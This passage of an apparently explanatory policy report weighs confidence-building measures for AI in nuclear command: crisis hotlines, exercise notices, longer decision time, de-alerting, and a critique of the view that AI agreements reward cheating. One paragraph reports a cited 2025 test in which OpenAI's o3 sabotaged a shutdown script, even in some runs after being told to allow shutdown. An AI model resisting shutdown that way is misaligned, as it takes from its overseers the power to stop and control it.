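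China and the US also promised at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The memorandum may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, because officers in a crisis will often not know whether AI caused what they are seeing. Gryazin recommends testing hotlines regularly and adding AI incidents to the existing procedures.

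Gryazin also suggests advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce major activities. An officer who knew that unusual bomber flights were part of an announced exercise would find a program's alarm about them less convincing. But an attacker could disguise its preparations as an exercise, so officers would still have reason to check further.

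### Giving leaders more time

A state can lengthen its own decision time by changing its war plans. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need eight to detect and confirm it, and crews need seven to receive an order and launch. A leader who plans to fire before it lands has at most 15 minutes to decide. If the plan is to retaliate only after nuclear explosions confirm the attack, the leader can take hours, and will know that an alarm was false when nothing explodes.

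The drawback is that missiles in silos may not survive. A state with 300 warheads in silos and 100 on submarines at sea could lose all 300 and still retaliate with the other 100. Its leaders would have to judge whether those 100 are enough to deter an attack.

A government can easily change the plan, but it can change it back just as easily. De-alerting changes the weapons themselves, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles, which also protects against an unauthorised launch. But in a crisis, each side might rush to put its warheads back and take the other's rush as preparation for an attack. Each side would be under less pressure to rush if it kept its survivable forces ready and de-alerted only the vulnerable ones.

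Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' study wanted any AI in nuclear command to give leaders more time, so that someone could check for false alarms and deception before an irreversible decision.

### How the Institute for Security and Technology arranged the options

Wehsener and colleagues wrote their study for the same institute that ran the 2025 workshop. After interviews, discussions and a table-top exercise, they sorted possible confidence-building measures into four groups: limits on the use of AI, standards for safe and responsible use, better crisis communication, and education and shared knowledge. They set out 12 scales that run from less to more effort and international collaboration, rather than scoring the measures for feasibility or for how much danger each would remove.

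| Measure | Least effort and collaboration | Most effort and collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | An official says the state would not build an automated retaliation system with AI | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| Testing standards | An official promises internal standards for nuclear systems | Countries agree on standards and allow inspections |
| Communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | The American, Russian and Chinese leaders use a shared hotline |
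| Crisis response | One agency sets up a team for AI incidents | Several countries let their teams work together |

The scales show that a government can start small on almost any of these measures. They work less well for measures that take a lot of effort but need no foreign partner, such as the American fail-safe review, which took more than two years. The easiest step is also not necessarily a useful one. A WhatsApp message from an ambassador might clear up a minor incident, but a commander is unlikely to call off a nuclear alert because of one.

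### The case that agreements reward cheating

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will make the United States comply, and because it is behind in advanced models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent made a similar point in May 2026, saying that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead.

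Dodge and Hochberg cite the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not punish. They add that a state that obeys a treaty learns less about the forbidden weapons than one that cheats. They think verification is impossible for AI because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and to develop AI as fast as possible.

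States have a mixed record of detecting treaty violations. The United States caught the Soviet Union building the Krasnoyarsk radar and eventually got it dismantled, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years in secret. A hidden AI link would be more like the biological weapons programme. A promise that puts the side that keeps it at a real military disadvantage is therefore a poor idea without a way to check compliance.

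But their paper is about AI capability in general, and much of its argument does not apply to links with nuclear command. The United States could develop better models without slowing down and still keep them away from launch systems. It could also comply and still learn about a forbidden link by studying it on a test network. Denying China chips would not help much, because a program that sorts infrared signals needs few of them. The point about the laggard does apply where speed matters, because the state with better AI gives up more by using it slowly.

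Dodge and Hochberg also describe a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. In 79 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and it did so in seven of 100 even after being told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI models may act as agents in their own right. If they are correct, the expected harm from accidents is high, and a state has more reason to keep such models out of nuclear command whatever China does.

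An unchecked pledge could also make people feel safe when they are not. Dodge and Hochberg quote the scholar Hedley Bull, who wrote in 1965 of victims who "placed their trust in a logic of history which deserted them". In the third version of the game, a state that trusts a cheating rival gets −10, when it could have had −8 by coupling tightly. A state that wrongly distrusts an honest rival gets −2 instead of 0, and if the rival responds in kind, both fall to −8. Since both mistakes can do harm, the value of a pledge depends on how much it should change anyone's estimate of whether the rival will keep its word. A bare statement should change that estimate very little, while a visible step that requires a sacrifice, such as moving warheads into storage, should change it more.

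### If the other side cheats

One can test each measure by asking whether a state would still want it after learning that its rival had never kept its side.

| Measure | What the honest state still gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Fewer faults in its own systems | Very little, if it keeps the findings secret |
| No automated launch | Protection from its own software | Failing to retaliate if its leaders die |
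| Hotline | A way to ask and explain | Believing a lie |
| Notices of incidents and exercises | Fewer misreadings of its own actions | Revealing faults while its rival reveals none |
| Shared test methods | Perhaps a safer rival | Helping its rival build better systems |
| More decision time | Protection from its own false alarms | Losing vulnerable missiles |
| Looser coupling in conventional forces | Fewer accidents of its own | Losing to a faster enemy |

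States can conduct fail-safe reviews without verification because the value of these reviews does not depend on the rival. A state can also accept a ban on automated launch if it is confident that someone with launch authority would survive an attack. Hotlines are useful without verification too, provided that officers treat what they hear as one piece of evidence among several.

Without verification, states can notify each other about alerts and faults and share tests, but only if they choose carefully what to disclose. A state can safely explain an alert that its rival's satellites have already detected, but it has less reason to report a fault that nobody outside noticed. It can publish general test methods more safely than the results for a particular warning system.

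A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can give its leaders more time to decide whether to launch, even if it cannot verify that rivals are doing the same. This may be too risky for a state whose forces cannot survive one. Investing in submarines or mobile missiles could make the risk acceptable, though a rival might see that investment as a threat.

Looser coupling in conventional forces fails the test wherever speed decides battles. A state could still slow down the few conventional actions most likely to set off a nuclear response, such as attacks on satellites that also serve nuclear forces. It would lose some speed, but waiting for a human to approve such an attack would also protect it from the retaliation the attack might provoke.
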